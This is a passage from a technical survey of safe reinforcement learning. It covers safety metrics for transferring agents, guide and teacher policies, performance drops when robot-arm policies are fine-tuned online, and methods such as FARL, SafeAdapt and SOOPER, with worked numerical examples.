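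Suppose the cost limit is 25 per episode and an agent that learns from scratch starts at a cost of 100. An agent with transfer that starts at 40 has a safety jump-start of 60. If it starts at 10, its safety jump-start is 75 rather than 90, because Yang and colleagues don't count reductions below the limit. If the agent from scratch needs 400,000 steps to get within the limit and the agent with transfer needs 100,000, the difference in time to safety is 300,000 steps.

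The 2022 version also ranks the measures. Safety comes first, and researchers should compare agents on reward only if none of them violates the constraints.

Zubia, Simão and Jansen (2025), in *Robust Transfer of Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning Agents*, later gave exact definitions. They express the safety jump-start as a relative change:

$$J=\mathbb{E}\!\left[\frac{\tilde c-\tilde c_{\text{scratch}}}{\tilde c_{\text{scratch}}}\right]\qquad \tilde c=\max(d,\;\text{cost of the first episode})$$

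where d is the cost limit. Negative values are good in this version. The agent that begins at 40 scores −60%, and the one that begins at 10 scores −75%. They describe −100% as a fully safe transfer, although by this formula a score can only come close to it, and only if learning from scratch begins far above the limit. Their definition of time to safety is strict: an agent has become safe only when all its later episodes stay within the limit too.

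Neither the safety jump-start nor the time to safety measures the total harm. Suppose two agents both start with a cost of 40, and both stay within the limit of 25 from episode 101 onward. In between, one has a cost of 26 per episode and the other has a cost of 200. They score the same on both measures, but the second agent accumulates nearly eight times as much cost over those 100 episodes.

### When a safe guide stays safe

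Yang and colleagues prove that a policy that is safe in the source task is also safe in the target task, provided that three assumptions hold:

- The robot has the same actions in both tasks.
- The cost limit in the source task is no higher than the limit in the target task.
- A mapping translates each state of the target task into a state of the source task without losing anything that affects cost.

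The mapping is necessary because the guide can only interpret states of the source task. In their experiments, the student has sensors for hazards and for the goal, while the guide has only the hazard sensors, so the mapping drops the goal readings. The third assumption requires that if two target states become the same source state, every action must have the same expected future cost in both. Write Ξ for the mapping, d for the limits and Q^c for the expected future cost of an action when the guide acts from then on. Then

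$$Q^{c}_{\text{target}}(s,a)=Q^{c}_{\text{source}}(\Xi(s),a)\le d_{\text{source}}\le d_{\text{target}}$$

The equality follows from the assumption about the mapping. The first inequality holds because the guide is safe in the source task, and the second holds by the assumption about the limits.

The proof can fail, for example, for a warehouse robot whose guide learned with an empty cargo bed. The empty robot travels at 2 metres per second and slows down by 2 metres per second every second, so it needs 1 metre to stop. The guide learns to brake 1.5 metres before a shelf, and its cost is 0. In the target task, the robot carries heavy boxes and can brake only half as hard, so it needs 2 metres. The mapping drops the weight of the load because the source task had no loads. The guide therefore receives the same state whether the robot is empty or loaded, so it still brakes 1.5 metres before the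 shelf, and the loaded robot hits it.

If the loaded robot approaches a shelf 30 times per episode, its cost is 30. With a limit of 5 in both tasks, the inequalities still hold for the source task, but the equality at the start of the chain is false. The guide can't detect this because its inputs don't include the weight. Adding the weight to those inputs and training the guide with loads would fix the mapping.

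The theorem also covers only the guide. A student that heads for a goal behind a hazard has a higher expected cost than one that heads for a goal in the open, even if the hazards are in the same places, so its cost depends on readings that the mapping drops. The theorem therefore does not show that the student is safe, or that an episode is safe when the student starts it and the guide finishes it. The evidence for these claims comes from experiments.

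### Results in three navigation tasks

Yang and colleagues tested the method on three Safety Gym tasks in which a robot has to reach a goal. They trained every method ten times.

| Task | Robot | Objects to avoid | What changes between episodes | Cost limit |
|---|---|---|---|---:|
| Static | Point | 1 hazard | neither hazard nor goal | 5 |
| Semi-dynamic | Car | 4 hazards, 4 vases | the goal | 8 |
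| Dynamic | Point | 8 hazards, 1 vase | all positions | 25 |

Only the guide with control-switch and Expert Guided Policy Optimization (EGPO) stayed within the limit throughout training in all three tasks. EGPO had an advantage because it relies on an expert that has already learned the target task. EGPO's student never became safe without the expert, whereas the safe guide's student did.

The two methods that learned from scratch, CPO and SAC-Lagrangian, exceeded the limit early in training. In the dynamic task, they stayed above it throughout training. The guide with linear decay also failed to keep the robot safe in the two harder tasks.

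Yang and colleagues also pretrained CPO and SAC-Lagrangian without the goal, then let the same policy continue learning on the target task. This had no clear safety benefit and sometimes made the results worse, which seems to conflict with Knight and Achiam's finding that a pretrained Doggo had a much lower total cost. The results probably differ because the hallway robot was rewarded for moving forward both before and after the transfer, while Yang and colleagues changed the reward from covering distance to reaching a goal. They suspect that the pretrained policies had trouble adapting to the new reward.

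They then removed or changed parts of the method, one at a time, and report the results for the static task:

| Version | Cost during training | Effect on the student |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | within the limit | learns a safe policy with a high return |
| Only the student acts | above the limit early on | ends up about as good |
| Only the guide acts | within the limit | does not learn a safe optimal policy |
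| Weight of imitation fixed, or lowered on a schedule | within the limit | learns more slowly |
| Guide with no reward for covering distance | within the limit | learns more slowly |

So the guide protected the robot early in training by taking control, not by giving the student an example to imitate. Adjusting the weight of imitation made the student learn faster but had no visible effect on safety. Because the guide took control, how much it explored also mattered. Without the reward for distance, it was safe but explored little, and the student needed more interactions to find a good policy.

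These plots show averages over ten runs, so individual episodes could exceed the limit even where the curve stays below it. The 2022 version's claim that the method "almost completely" prevents violations seems more careful.

### Harm while the guide is learning

All these costs are counted from the student's first episode. The guide had to learn what a hazard is by driving into hazards, and Yang and colleagues count neither the harm nor the practice time. Knight and Achiam's total also omits Doggo's collisions with walls before the transfer.

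The usual reply to this objection is that the source task is a simulator, and where that is true, collisions during the guide's training do no damage. Yang and colleagues add that engineers can reuse a guide, which spreads the effort of training it over many tasks. The same argument would apply to harm if the guide learned in a real laboratory. Suppose its training causes 10,000 unsafe steps and it then prevents 3,000 in each target task. The guide would reduce the total number of unsafe steps only if it were used for at least four tasks.

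But the reply depends on a good simulator. Qisong Yang's dissertation, *Risk Aversion and Guided Exploration in Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, points out that many real-world problems have no simulator that is accurate enough. The engineers can then train the guide on real equipment, where its collisions are real, or in a crude simulator, where it may learn to brake for a robot that stops more easily than the real one. Training in the crude simulator causes no harm in the source task, but the theorem no longer applies.

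### Guides trained with disturbances

Zubia, Simão and Jansen (2024), in *Robustifying RL Agents for Safe Transfer through Action Disturbances*, tried to prepare the guide for such differences. They disturbed its actions while it learned in the source task, on the theory that an unexpected push resembles an unexpected change in friction or weight. In one variant, the action was a blend of the guide's choice and random noise:

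$$a=(1-\alpha)\,a_{\text{guide}}+\alpha\,a_{\text{noise}}$$

In another variant, the disturbance came from an adversary whose objective was to maximise cost. In a third, the guide received extra reward for varying its actions.

To test the guides, they changed the mass and friction of the robot to between 0.5 and 1.5 times their original values. With eight values for each, there were 64 combinations. The table gives each guide's expected cost in its worst combination, for five of the seven noise levels they tried:

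| Noise level α | One hazard (limit 5) | Five hazards (limit 8) | Eight hazards, eight vases (limit 25) |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 805 | 863 | 537 |
| 0.12 | 874 | 843 | 90 |
| 0.23 | 2.3 | 91 | 286 |
| 0.29 | 3.2 | 96 | 859 |
| 0.35 | 135 | 272 | 834 |

Without noise, a guide that had learned to be safe could become extremely dangerous when the physics changed. In the simplest environment, moderate noise cut its worst-case cost from 805 to below the limit of 5. In the other two environments, no guide stayed within the limit in every combination, and some noise levels made the worst case worse. Zubia and colleagues warn that these results come from one batch of guides, so they do not show which noise level is best.

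A guide that is safe on its own can also be bad at rescuing a student. In the simplest environment, the guide with noise level 0.29 had a worst-case cost of only 3.2. But when it helped a student whose policy includes some randomness, the worst-case safety jump-start was +195%, meaning the student began with almost three times the cost of one that learned from scratch. Averaged over all 64 combinations, the jump-start was −19%.

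Zubia and colleagues explain that a policy of doing nothing can be perfectly safe but useless for training a student. The takeover rule may make this worse. A guide that tends to stand still is safe in open space, but under control-switch it often takes over when the robot is already in a hazard, where standing still has a cost at every step.

They followed one student throughout its training in the environment with five hazards. Its robot had 1.5 times the mass and half the friction of the guide's robot, the combination that was hardest for the average guide. With the guide trained at noise level 0.29, the safety jump-start was close to −100%, so training was safe from the start. Training was not safe from the start with a guide trained by Yang and colleagues' method. This shows that a fully safe transfer to different physics is possible, but not that it is typical. Over all 64 combinations,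 the worst safety jump-start with the guide trained at noise level 0.29 was +86% for a student with a random policy and −56% for one with a deterministic policy.

The 2025 version also extends the theorem to changed physics. Let δ be the largest difference between the physics of the source task and any physics the target task might have. If the guide is safe in the source task under every change of size δ or less, it is safe in the target task. However, the engineers can't calculate δ because they don't know the target's physics in advance. They also have no general formula for how much noise is needed to cover a given δ, and for a large δ there may be no policy that is safe under every change.

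### Lane changing with a teacher

Huang and colleagues apply the safe guide to simulated highway driving. Their teacher learns in a source task where it earns reward only for covering distance. The student must then move to the rightmost lane and keep driving safely and quickly. As in control-switch, the student starts each episode and the teacher may take over for the rest of it.

The main change is in the trigger. Yang and colleagues' guide takes over after any cost at all, but Huang and colleagues' teacher takes over only when the cost exceeds a threshold τ, which they update after each round of training:

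$$\tau\leftarrow\tau+\kappa\,(r^{*}-\hat r)$$

Here r̂ is the recent share of steps in which the teacher was in control, r* is the target for that share, and κ is 0.5. The threshold τ stays between zero and a fixed maximum. A target of 5% worked best in tests. If the teacher has been driving 25% of the time, the threshold falls by 0.1, and the teacher takes over sooner. If it has been driving 1% of the time, the threshold rises by 0.02, and the student gets more freedom. The minimum time gap to other vehicles is 1.2 seconds, so a threshold of 0.2 lets the student close the gap to 0.96 seconds before the teacher takes over.

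Huang and colleagues report a crash ratio 75% lower than that of PPO-Lagrangian. This figure describes the finished policy, not training. They trained each method for 500,000 steps and then ran 100 test episodes for each random seed, in three densities of traffic:

| Method | Crashes in light traffic | Medium traffic | Dense traffic |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Full method | 1% | 1% | 2% |
| EGPO | 1% | 3% | 4% |
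| Fine-tuning the teacher's policy | 2% | 3% | 5% |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 5% | 5% | 6% |
| Full method, but with fixed rules for intervention | 7% | 6% | 9% |

Averaged over the three densities, the crash ratio is 1.3% for the full method and 5.3% for PPO-Lagrangian, which gives the 75% reduction. Since PPO-Lagrangian learns from scratch, this reduction combines the benefit of having a teacher with the benefit of using it well. The full method's crash ratio is 50% lower than that of EGPO and 60% lower than that of fine-tuning, the two other methods that reuse the source policy. The percentages in the table are small and rounded, so one more crash per hundred episodes would change these reductions considerably.

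Huang and colleagues plot cost and crashes during training but give no totals. They report that their method kept the crash ratio low throughout training and had the lowest cost for most of it. In a separate test in medium traffic, an untrained student crashed in 75% of episodes and the teacher in 1%, which suggests how much a teacher could help at the start of training. The teacher drove too slowly to perform well, with an average reward of 30. The finished student averaged 47 and also crashed in only 1% of episodes.

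Having a teacher does not guarantee a safer student. In the last row of the table, where the teacher intervened by fixed rules, the finished student crashed more often than one trained by PPO-Lagrangian with no teacher. When Huang and colleagues also removed the imitation reward and the weighting of the teacher's samples, the crash ratio rose to between 34% and 39%. A student that rarely has to get itself out of danger during training may not learn how.

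Huang and colleagues also tested the finished policies among cars that followed paths recorded on a US highway. Their method crashed in 9% of episodes, compared with 10% for fine-tuning, 11% for EGPO and 15% for PPO-Lagrangian. Its crash rate was therefore 40% lower than PPO-Lagrangian's, rather than 75% lower, and its advantage over fine-tuning the teacher nearly disappeared. Cars on recorded paths do not brake or swerve to avoid the agent, which may account for some of the additional crashes. The researchers' theorem limits only how far the reward earned during training can differ from the teacher's, and they do not claim that their method guarantees safety.

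## Robot arms: failures while a pretrained policy is fine-tuned

The safe guide in the previous section had to drive into hazards to learn what they were. Robot arm engineers often avoid this by training the first policy on recordings, such as those of a person steering the arm through the task by remote control. Researchers call this offline reinforcement learning. The arm doesn't move while the policy learns, so it can't break anything.

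The engineers then let the policy control the real arm and improve by trial and error, a stage known as online fine-tuning. *Robo-Dopamine* (2025) describes a typical setup that starts from only 20 to 30 human demonstrations and then mixes them with the arm's own experience. The policy often gets worse when online fine-tuning begins, even though the transferred knowledge should fit well because it comes from recordings rather than from another task.

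### Why the policy gets worse at first

Many of these algorithms train two neural networks. The critic estimates Q-values, and the actor is the policy, which the algorithm adjusts towards actions with high estimates. The recordings contain only some of the possible actions, so the critic's estimates for the others have little basis in data, and some are too high.

*Fine-Tuning without Performance Degradation* (Wang, White and White, 2025) explains the consequences with a small example, given here with invented numbers. An arm has to pick up a glass. The recordings show it gripping the glass from the side, which works 80% of the time, and the critic correctly gives this grip a value of 0.8. Gripping from above has a Q-value of 0 and leads to a hand position that the recordings don't contain. The network happens to give that position a value of 2, although the glass always slips. The learning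 rate is 0.5 and there is no discounting.

| Attempt from above | Reason for the attempt | Value of the new position afterwards | Q-value of "from above" afterwards |
|---:|---|---:|---:|
| 1 | exploratory action | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | highest Q-value | 0.5 | 1 |
| 3 | highest Q-value | 0.25 | 0.75 |

After three dropped glasses, the Q-value is below 0.8 and the arm goes back to gripping from the side. Only the first drop came from an exploratory action, but that drop led to the other two by making a bad action look best. The arm can therefore fail even when it takes the action it rates highest, unlike the cliff agent with perfect Q-values, which fell only when it moved at random.

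One remedy is to make the critic pessimistic. Conservative Q-learning (CQL), a common offline algorithm, lowers the Q-values of actions that are missing from the recordings. Nakamoto, Zhai and colleagues (2023) found in *Cal-QL* that this can make the estimates too low. Suppose CQL has lowered the estimate for the side grip to −5, far below its true value of 0.8. The arm then tries a clumsier grip that works 30% of the time. Experience raises the estimate for the clumsy grip towards 0.3, well above −5, so the policy moves towards this worse grip until the critic has corrected its estimate for the side grip.

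Cal-QL stops lowering a Q-value once it falls below the value of a reference policy, usually the policy that produced the recordings. If the recorded attempts succeeded half the time, that threshold is 0.5, so a grip worth 0.3 no longer looks better than the side grip.

### Measurements of the early drop

In *Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning via Balanced Replay and Pessimistic Q-Ensemble*, Lee, Seo and colleagues (2021) measured the drop on a simulated running robot. When the robot learned only from new experience, its average return fell from about 4,500 to below 3,000. In another test, with a non-pessimistic critic, the return reached zero at one point. They reduced these drops by averaging several pessimistic critics and choosing recordings that resembled the robot's current behaviour.

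Nakamoto and colleagues compared methods on 11 simulated tasks, with scores out of 100. When a policy was pretrained with CQL and fine-tuned with SAC, a standard algorithm without pessimism, its average score fell from 42 to 29 during fine-tuning. On one kitchen task, it fell from 71 to 0. The average score for Cal-QL rose from 44 to 90.

Scores before and after fine-tuning may not show a drop in between. CQL's score on a pick-and-place task rose from 50 to 97, but it first lost its initial skill and needed a lot of practice to regain it. Nakamoto and colleagues therefore also report cumulative regret, scaled so that 1 is the worst possible result. Cal-QL averaged 0.22, while CQL averaged 0.41.

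The drop is worse when engineers discard the recordings before fine-tuning, which they may want to do if the dataset is very large. In *Efficient Online Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning Need Not Retain Offline Data*, Zhou, Peng and colleagues (2024) found that without the recordings, the success rates of CQL and another offline algorithm fell to nearly 0% on a simulated kitchen task and never recovered. They distinguish "unlearning", a drop from which the agent may recover, from "forgetting", which makes recovery nearly impossible.

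Their solution is a warm-up in which the pretrained policy runs unchanged for 5,000 steps. Learning then begins with this new experience in memory. A real arm inserting a peg improved from 13 successes in 20 trials to 20 in 20 after 18 minutes, including 11 minutes of warm-up. In simulation, performance still dropped at first but recovered quickly.

### What changed in 2025 and 2026

Wang and colleagues measured the size of the drop as

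$$\text{degradation}=\frac{\min(p_1,p_2,\ldots)-p_0}{p_0}$$

where p₀ is the performance of the pretrained policy and p₁, p₂ and so on are the results during fine-tuning. If the success rate falls from 80% to 20%, the degradation is −75%. In two of three simulated robots, fine-tuning with SAC brought every policy down to a nearly random level before it recovered. In the third, the better policies had the larger drops.

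Cautious algorithms largely avoided the drop but learned slowly. Wang and colleagues tried a compromise in which the old policy controls the first part of each episode and the new policy takes over near the end, when there is less time for one mistake to lead to others. The new policy controls more of the episode as its estimated performance improves. This method improved performance about as much as SAC did, with much less degradation.

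*What Matters for Simulation-to-Online Reinforcement Learning on Real Robots* (As, Tirumala and colleagues, 2026) studied the problem in more than 100 training runs on an arm, a four-legged robot and a model race car. The policies had been pretrained in simulators rather than on recordings, but the same failure occurred. The critic overestimated the value of some actions, the policy shifted towards them, and the robot ended up in situations where the critic's estimates were even less reliable.

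They found that the critic needs time to correct itself before the policy changes. Their analysis gives the bound

$$\text{distortion of a policy update}\;\le\;\beta\,C\,q^{M}e$$

where e is the critic's error, M is the number of critic updates before each policy update, and q is the largest fraction of the error that remains after one critic update. β is the policy's learning rate, and C measures how strongly the critic's error affects the policy. If q is 0.9, one critic update leaves 90% of the error and 20 updates leave 12%. On the real robots, As and colleagues updated the policy once for every 20 critic updates and lowered its learning rate. All three robots improved. With a policy update after every critic update, none of them did, even after a warm-up.

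*FORCE* (Zhang, Lou and colleagues, 2026) combines a warm-up with a filter that makes the policy imitate only actions with above-average Q-values. On six tasks with a real arm, the average success rate rose from 48.3% to 98.3% without human corrections during learning. In simulation, performance fell immediately without the warm-up.

The early drop is therefore often avoidable, though *Active Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2026) finds that fine-tuning can still make a policy worse, depending on the algorithm, its settings and the environment. These studies measure success or reward rather than damage. An arm whose success rate falls from 80% to 20% fails four times as often, but the success rate doesn't distinguish a missed grip from a broken glass. In the work by As and colleagues, people still had to reset the robots and keep them safe.

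### Failure-Aware RL

In *Failure-Aware RL*, Li, Lei and colleagues (2026) count harmful failures separately. They define an intervention-requiring failure as one that a person has to put right, such as spilled water, a broken object, an object knocked out of reach or a damaged arm. The cost is 1 for a step with such a failure and 0 otherwise, including when the arm misses a grip but can try again.

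Their method, FARL, trains three components before the arm starts to practise:

- The task policy learns from demonstrations of the task.
- The recovery policy learns from demonstrations of how to get away from a situation that is about to go wrong.
- The world model, a neural network that predicts what will happen next, learns from task demonstrations and from recorded failures.

Before each step, the task policy proposes an action. The world model predicts the resulting state and the cost, asks the task policy what it would do next, and repeats this for a small number of steps, H. FARL then adds up the predicted costs:

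$$C_H=\sum_{i=0}^{H}\gamma_{\text{risk}}^{\,i}\,\hat c_{t+i}$$

Here ĉ is the predicted cost of a step, and γ_risk is a discount factor. If the sum is above a threshold, the arm takes the recovery policy's action instead. Suppose the predicted costs for the next three steps are 0, 0.1 and 0.6, and γ_risk is 0.9. The sum is 0 + 0.09 + 0.486, or about 0.58, so with a threshold of 0.3 the arm takes the recovery policy's action.

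FARL's recovery policy can't repair a broken glass. Unlike the safe guide, FARL tries to act before the failure, and it returns control as soon as the task policy proposes an action that passes the check.

The task policy learns with PPO, in the form used by Uni-O4, an earlier method for fine-tuning. PPO maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\min\left(wA,\;\operatorname{clip}(w,\,1-\eta,\,1+\eta)\,A\right)\right]\qquad w=\frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(a\mid s)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a\mid s)}$$

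The advantage A is how much better an action is than the policy's average in that state, and η limits the size of each change. With η at 0.2, raising the probability of a good action from 50% to 60% improves the objective, but raising it further in the same round doesn't improve it any more. PPO learns from actions that the robot has taken, so overestimating the value of an untried action cannot directly make the policy more likely to choose it. The training data also includes the recovery policy's actions, but the recovery policy and the world model stay fixed.

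Li and colleagues argue that replacing risky actions also improves learning. Let p be the probability that the task policy proposes a risky action, δ the difference in average advantage between safe and risky actions, and e the rate at which the recovery policy fails to choose a safe action. They show that the extra improvement is at least pδ(1 − e), minus an error term proportional to e. This result assumes that safe actions are also better for the task, which is false if a fast, risky push earns more reward than a slow, safe one. The formula also has no term for errors in the world model.

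### Failures and final performance

Li and colleagues first tested FARL on four simulated tasks, with a million steps of fine-tuning in each. FARL had 43.6% fewer episodes with failures than Uni-O4 on average, and 65.8% fewer in the best case. They also replaced parts of FARL to see which ones mattered. In one variant, the critic from Recovery RL, an earlier method, estimated the risk without simulating future steps. In another, the arm searched for a safe action with the world model instead of using a recovery policy.

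| Task | What counts as a failure | FARL | Recovery RL's critic | Search instead of recovery policy |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Bounded Push | puck leaves the work area | 951 | 1,251 | 1,112 |
| Bounded Soccer | ball leaves the field | 879 | 1,687 | 2,023 |
| Fragile Push Wall | object hits a wall | 3,393 | 4,234 | 3,753 |
| Obstructed Push | collision with a vase | 1,915 | 2,175 | 2,229 |

FARL had the fewest failures in every task, and its advantage was largest with the rolling ball. In Obstructed Push, its results varied by about 700 episodes between runs, so the differences there are weak evidence. The totals are still high. At one minute per failure, a person would need 57 hours to correct the failures in Fragile Push Wall.

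Li and colleagues also fine-tuned the same pretrained policy with three algorithms for constrained learning: PPO-Lagrangian, CPO and P3O, which adds a penalty to PPO. FARL earned far higher returns than these three. In Bounded Push, its return was 4,594, compared with 421 for the best of them. The comparison covers only returns, so it doesn't show which method had the fewest failures.

They then trained a real arm on three tasks for 50 episodes each. It had to push an object around a wall, push one past a decorative flower that a person kept moving, and kick a ball across uneven artificial turf. FARL reduced failures by 73.1% on average compared with Uni-O4. This figure is based on steps in failure rather than failed episodes, so some of the reduction may come from shorter failures.

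| Real task | Uni-O4, return before → after | FARL, return before → after |
|---|---:|---:|
| Fragile Push Wall | 343 → 369 | 350 → 364 |
| Disturbed Push | 263 → 308 | 321 → 385 |
| Bounded Soccer | 513 → 616 | 579 → 639 |

The paper's main performance figure, an average gain of 11.3%, matches FARL's improvement over its own starting returns. By the same calculation, Uni-O4 improved by 15.0%. FARL still finished higher in two of the three tasks because it started higher. But the starting returns have standard deviations above 120, so these differences may be due to chance. The real-robot experiments are good evidence that FARL reduces failures without much loss of performance, but not that it makes the arm learn more.

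### What recovery costs

The world model has to be trained on examples of failure, so people deliberately steered the arm into failures for one of the three kinds of demonstration. Recording all three kinds took 30 to 60 minutes for each real task. As with the safe guide, the count of failures starts after this stage, so it excludes these. The exclusion matters little if engineers can replace a fragile object with an unbreakable one (the object in the wall task was only assumed to be fragile), but it matters more if failures damage the arm itself.

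The real system ran at about five steps per second, so 10 to 20 minutes of recorded failures amount to 3,000 to 6,000 steps. Simulation allowed far more failure data, between 20,000 and 200,000 steps per task.

Recovery can also slow learning through false alarms. Suppose the task policy proposes a risky action in 200 of 10,000 steps. The world model flags 70% of the risky actions and 5% of the safe ones, and the recovery policy fails in one of every ten real emergencies.

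| | Steps |
|---|---:|
| Risky actions proposed | 200 |
| Detected | 140 |
| Missed | 60 |
| Detected, but recovery fails | 14 |
| False alarms | 490 |

The arm takes 74 risky actions instead of 200, a reduction of 63%. But the recovery policy takes control 630 times, and 490 of those interventions are unnecessary. A higher threshold would reduce the false alarms but miss more real dangers. Since the world model doesn't change during fine-tuning, it can keep blocking the same harmless action, even if the best way to do the task requires that action. Karimpanal and colleagues' agent skipped its check in 5% of cases, but FARL has no such exception.

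Failures missing from the world model's training data are harder to handle. In simulation, Li and colleagues collected failures by adding noise to the pretrained policy, so that they would resemble the failures expected during fine-tuning. But fine-tuning changes the policy, and an arm that learns to kick harder may send the ball over a part of the boundary that it never reached before. The world model's prediction there is a guess, like the critic's rating of the grip from above. If it predicts no failure, the recovery policy never acts. Li and colleagues suggest training large world models on failures from many tasks and robots, which might detect more of these new failures.

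A correct prediction can also come too late. If the model predicted five steps ahead, the arm would have about one second of warning. That may be enough to stop a push, but not a ball that left the gripper two seconds before reaching the boundary.

### SafeAdapt and exploratory actions

FARL checks each action but can't prove that the check is right. *SAFEADAPT* (Anisimov, Belardinelli and Wicker, 2026) addresses how to adapt a policy to a new task without losing its safe behaviour on the old one. It offers a proof by restricting how far fine-tuning can change the policy.

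The engineers first list every unsafe action for the old task, meaning any action that could lead directly to an unsafe state. SafeAdapt then calculates an interval around each weight of the policy network, so that any network whose weights all lie within these intervals is safe on the old task. After each update, it moves any weight that has left its interval back to the nearest edge. For example, if the interval runs from 0.75 to 0.85 and an update changes the weight to 0.91, SafeAdapt sets it to 0.85.

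Anisimov and colleagues tested this in small grid worlds. In Frozen Lake, the agent crosses a lake with holes in the ice, and the holes are in different places in the two tasks. The table shows the results on a 4-by-4 grid after adaptation. Elastic weight consolidation, a standard method, discourages changes to weights that were important for the old task.

| Method | Safe episodes on the old task | Success on the new task |
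|---|---:|---:|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 10% | 100% |
| Elastic weight consolidation | 60% | 100% |
| SafeAdapt | 100% | 100% |

Anisimov and colleagues define a policy as safe if its most probable action is safe in every state where some action is unsafe. They assume the agent always takes this action once it is in use, and they explicitly leave random sampling out of the analysis. During fine-tuning with PPO, however, the agent explores by sampling its actions at random.

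The condition behind the proof shows how much risk this leaves. Let M be the largest number of safe actions in any state that also has an unsafe one. SafeAdapt requires the safe actions to have a total probability above

$$\frac{M}{1+M}$$

in each of these states. At least one safe action then has a probability above 1/(1 + M), while all the unsafe actions together have less than that, so the most probable action must be safe. With three safe actions and one unsafe one, as on the edge of the cliff, the threshold is 75%. A policy could meet it and still choose the unsafe action almost 25% of the time. If it passed ten such cells in a row, its chance of choosing only safe actions could be as low as 0.75^10, or about 6%. The epsilon-greedy agent on the cliff, with ε at 0.1, had a 78% chance of getting across.

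The guarantee therefore doesn't cover exploratory actions between updates, even on the old task. On the new task, it doesn't cover the most probable action either, because the list of unsafe actions is for the old task. An agent that adapts to a lake with new holes can fall into them while it learns, and the results above don't include these falls.

A stricter threshold would partly close the gap. If the safe actions had to have a total probability above 99.9%, an agent that sampled from the same probabilities would have at least a 99% chance of passing ten dangerous cells safely on the old task. But narrower intervals would leave less room to learn the new task, and the agent would explore less near danger. The new task would need its own list of unsafe actions.

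SafeAdapt also can't yet replace FARL's check on a robot arm, because it needs a finite set of states and a label for every unsafe action, whereas an arm's position varies continuously. Proving that cost stays within a limit in every episode of learning requires other assumptions, such as the cautious starting policy that SOOPER uses.

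## SOOPER: learning safely from a cautious starting policy

SOOPER is an algorithm that keeps an agent's expected cost within a budget in every episode of learning, including the first. Wendl, As and colleagues (2026) proved this guarantee under certain assumptions in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, and tested the algorithm in simulation and on a physical model race car. The agent starts with a policy that may be slow but is already safe in the environment where it will learn. No algorithm can guarantee safety from the first episode without some knowledge of this kind.

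### Why experience alone is not enough

Suppose a warehouse robot comes to an unmarked doorway. In building A, the doorway leads to a shortcut. In building B, it opens onto an empty lift shaft. The two buildings are otherwise identical, and the robot's sensors show the same dark opening in both. Since the robot's experience is the same in both buildings until it goes through, any learning algorithm must behave the same way in both until then. Therefore

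$$P(\text{robot falls down the shaft in B})=P(\text{robot finds the shortcut in A})$$

An algorithm with a 90% chance of finding the shortcut also has a 90% chance of falling, and it can rule out a fall only by never finding the shortcut. Practice in the rest of the building doesn't help, so the robot needs information from outside its own experience, such as a floor plan.

*Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes* (Moldovan and Abbeel, 2012) gives an example in which the danger lies in getting back. An agent can leave its starting point for a second location, and a way back always exists. But the way back runs through one place in half of the worlds the agent considers possible and through another place in the other half, so an agent that makes the trip has to guess which way to return.

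Moldovan and Abbeel therefore define safety as the ability to return. A policy is safe at level δ if, when someone recalls the agent, a single return policy would bring it home with probability at least δ, averaged over the worlds the agent considers possible. In the example this probability is only 50%, although the agent is certain that a way back exists. They proved that deciding whether any safe policy exists is NP-hard, so no efficient general method is known. Their algorithm uses a stricter condition that a computer can check quickly.

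The usual assumption that every error is recoverable is formalized as ergodicity, which means that the agent can get from any state to any other. This fails for a helicopter, which can't return to flight after a crash. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) studies agents without assuming ergodicity. In any environment that a computer could simulate, these agents are guaranteed to eventually do as well as is still possible from wherever they have ended up.

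Cohen and colleagues proved that such an agent is either destroyed or incapacitated with probability 1 if the environment doesn't offer nearly maximal rewards forever. An incapacitated agent can no longer reach situations where it could be destroyed.

The proof resembles the example of the two buildings. Suppose the agent tries some course of action n times and never again. Another possible environment matches the real one exactly until the next try, then gives the maximum reward forever. The agent can't rule out this environment from its experience, and it would miss the reward if it stopped trying. To keep its guarantee, the agent must therefore keep trying everything forever. If something dangerous has a fixed chance of destroying the agent on each try, however small, the agent will eventually be destroyed.

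An agent can stop exploring if it gives up the guarantee and relies on its initial beliefs. In an example by Cohen and colleagues, one action always gives a reward of 0.5 per step. A second action either gives 0 until some unknown step and 1 from then on, or always gives 0. At the start, the agent believes there is a 25% chance that the second action already gives 1, so trying it once raises the expected reward per step from 0.5 to about 0.59. If the agent tries the action at step 100 and gets nothing, it puts the probability that the action will ever give a reward at 1 in 103. Another try would then lower the expected reward to 0.46 or less, so the agent stops, though it might have continued with other initial beliefs.

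### Sources of prior knowledge

A person can supply the missing knowledge during learning. Cohen and colleagues designed an agent called Mentee, which lets a mentor choose all its exploratory actions. In the limit, it performs at least as well as the mentor and stops deferring to them. The mentor doesn't have to be an expert, but must avoid the disasters that the engineers are worried about. The agent in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* also gets help from a mentor, and it applies what it learns in one state to similar states.

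Engineers can also supply the knowledge in advance. *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (2016) starts from a set of states and actions known to be safe. Its algorithm assumes that danger changes smoothly from one state to the next, so it can estimate how dangerous nearby states are before the agent visits them. Moldovan and Abbeel also consider it critical for safety that an agent can learn about an action before taking it.

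SOOPER relies on a similar smoothness assumption and on a policy known to be safe, which Wendl and colleagues call the prior policy. Engineers can train the prior policy in a simulator or on recorded data.

### Checking each action against the budget

Each round of learning has four steps:

1. The agent runs its current policy for one episode in the real environment, and checks every action before taking it.
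2. It adds the new experience to its data and retrains a model of the environment.
3. It uses the model to update its forecast of the cost of following the prior policy.
4. It trains a new policy inside the model.

The model consists of several neural networks that each predict the next state. It averages their predictions and uses the spread between them, σ, to measure uncertainty. The networks tend to agree where the agent has a lot of data.

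The forecast should hold for the worst environment that is still consistent with the data. Calculating that worst case directly is impractical, so SOOPER takes the average prediction and adds a penalty for uncertainty at every step:

$$Q_c(s,a)=\mathbb{E}_{\text{prior}}\!\left[\sum_{k=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{k}\left(c_k+\lambda\,\lVert\sigma_k\rVert\right)\right]$$

This is the forecast cost of taking action a now and following the prior policy from then on. The weight λ sets how strongly uncertainty counts. At step t, the agent takes the action proposed by its current policy only if

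$$\underbrace{\sum_{k<t}\gamma^{k}c_k}_{\text{cost so far}}+\underbrace{\gamma^{t}\,Q_c(s_t,a_t)}_{\text{forecast}}<d$$

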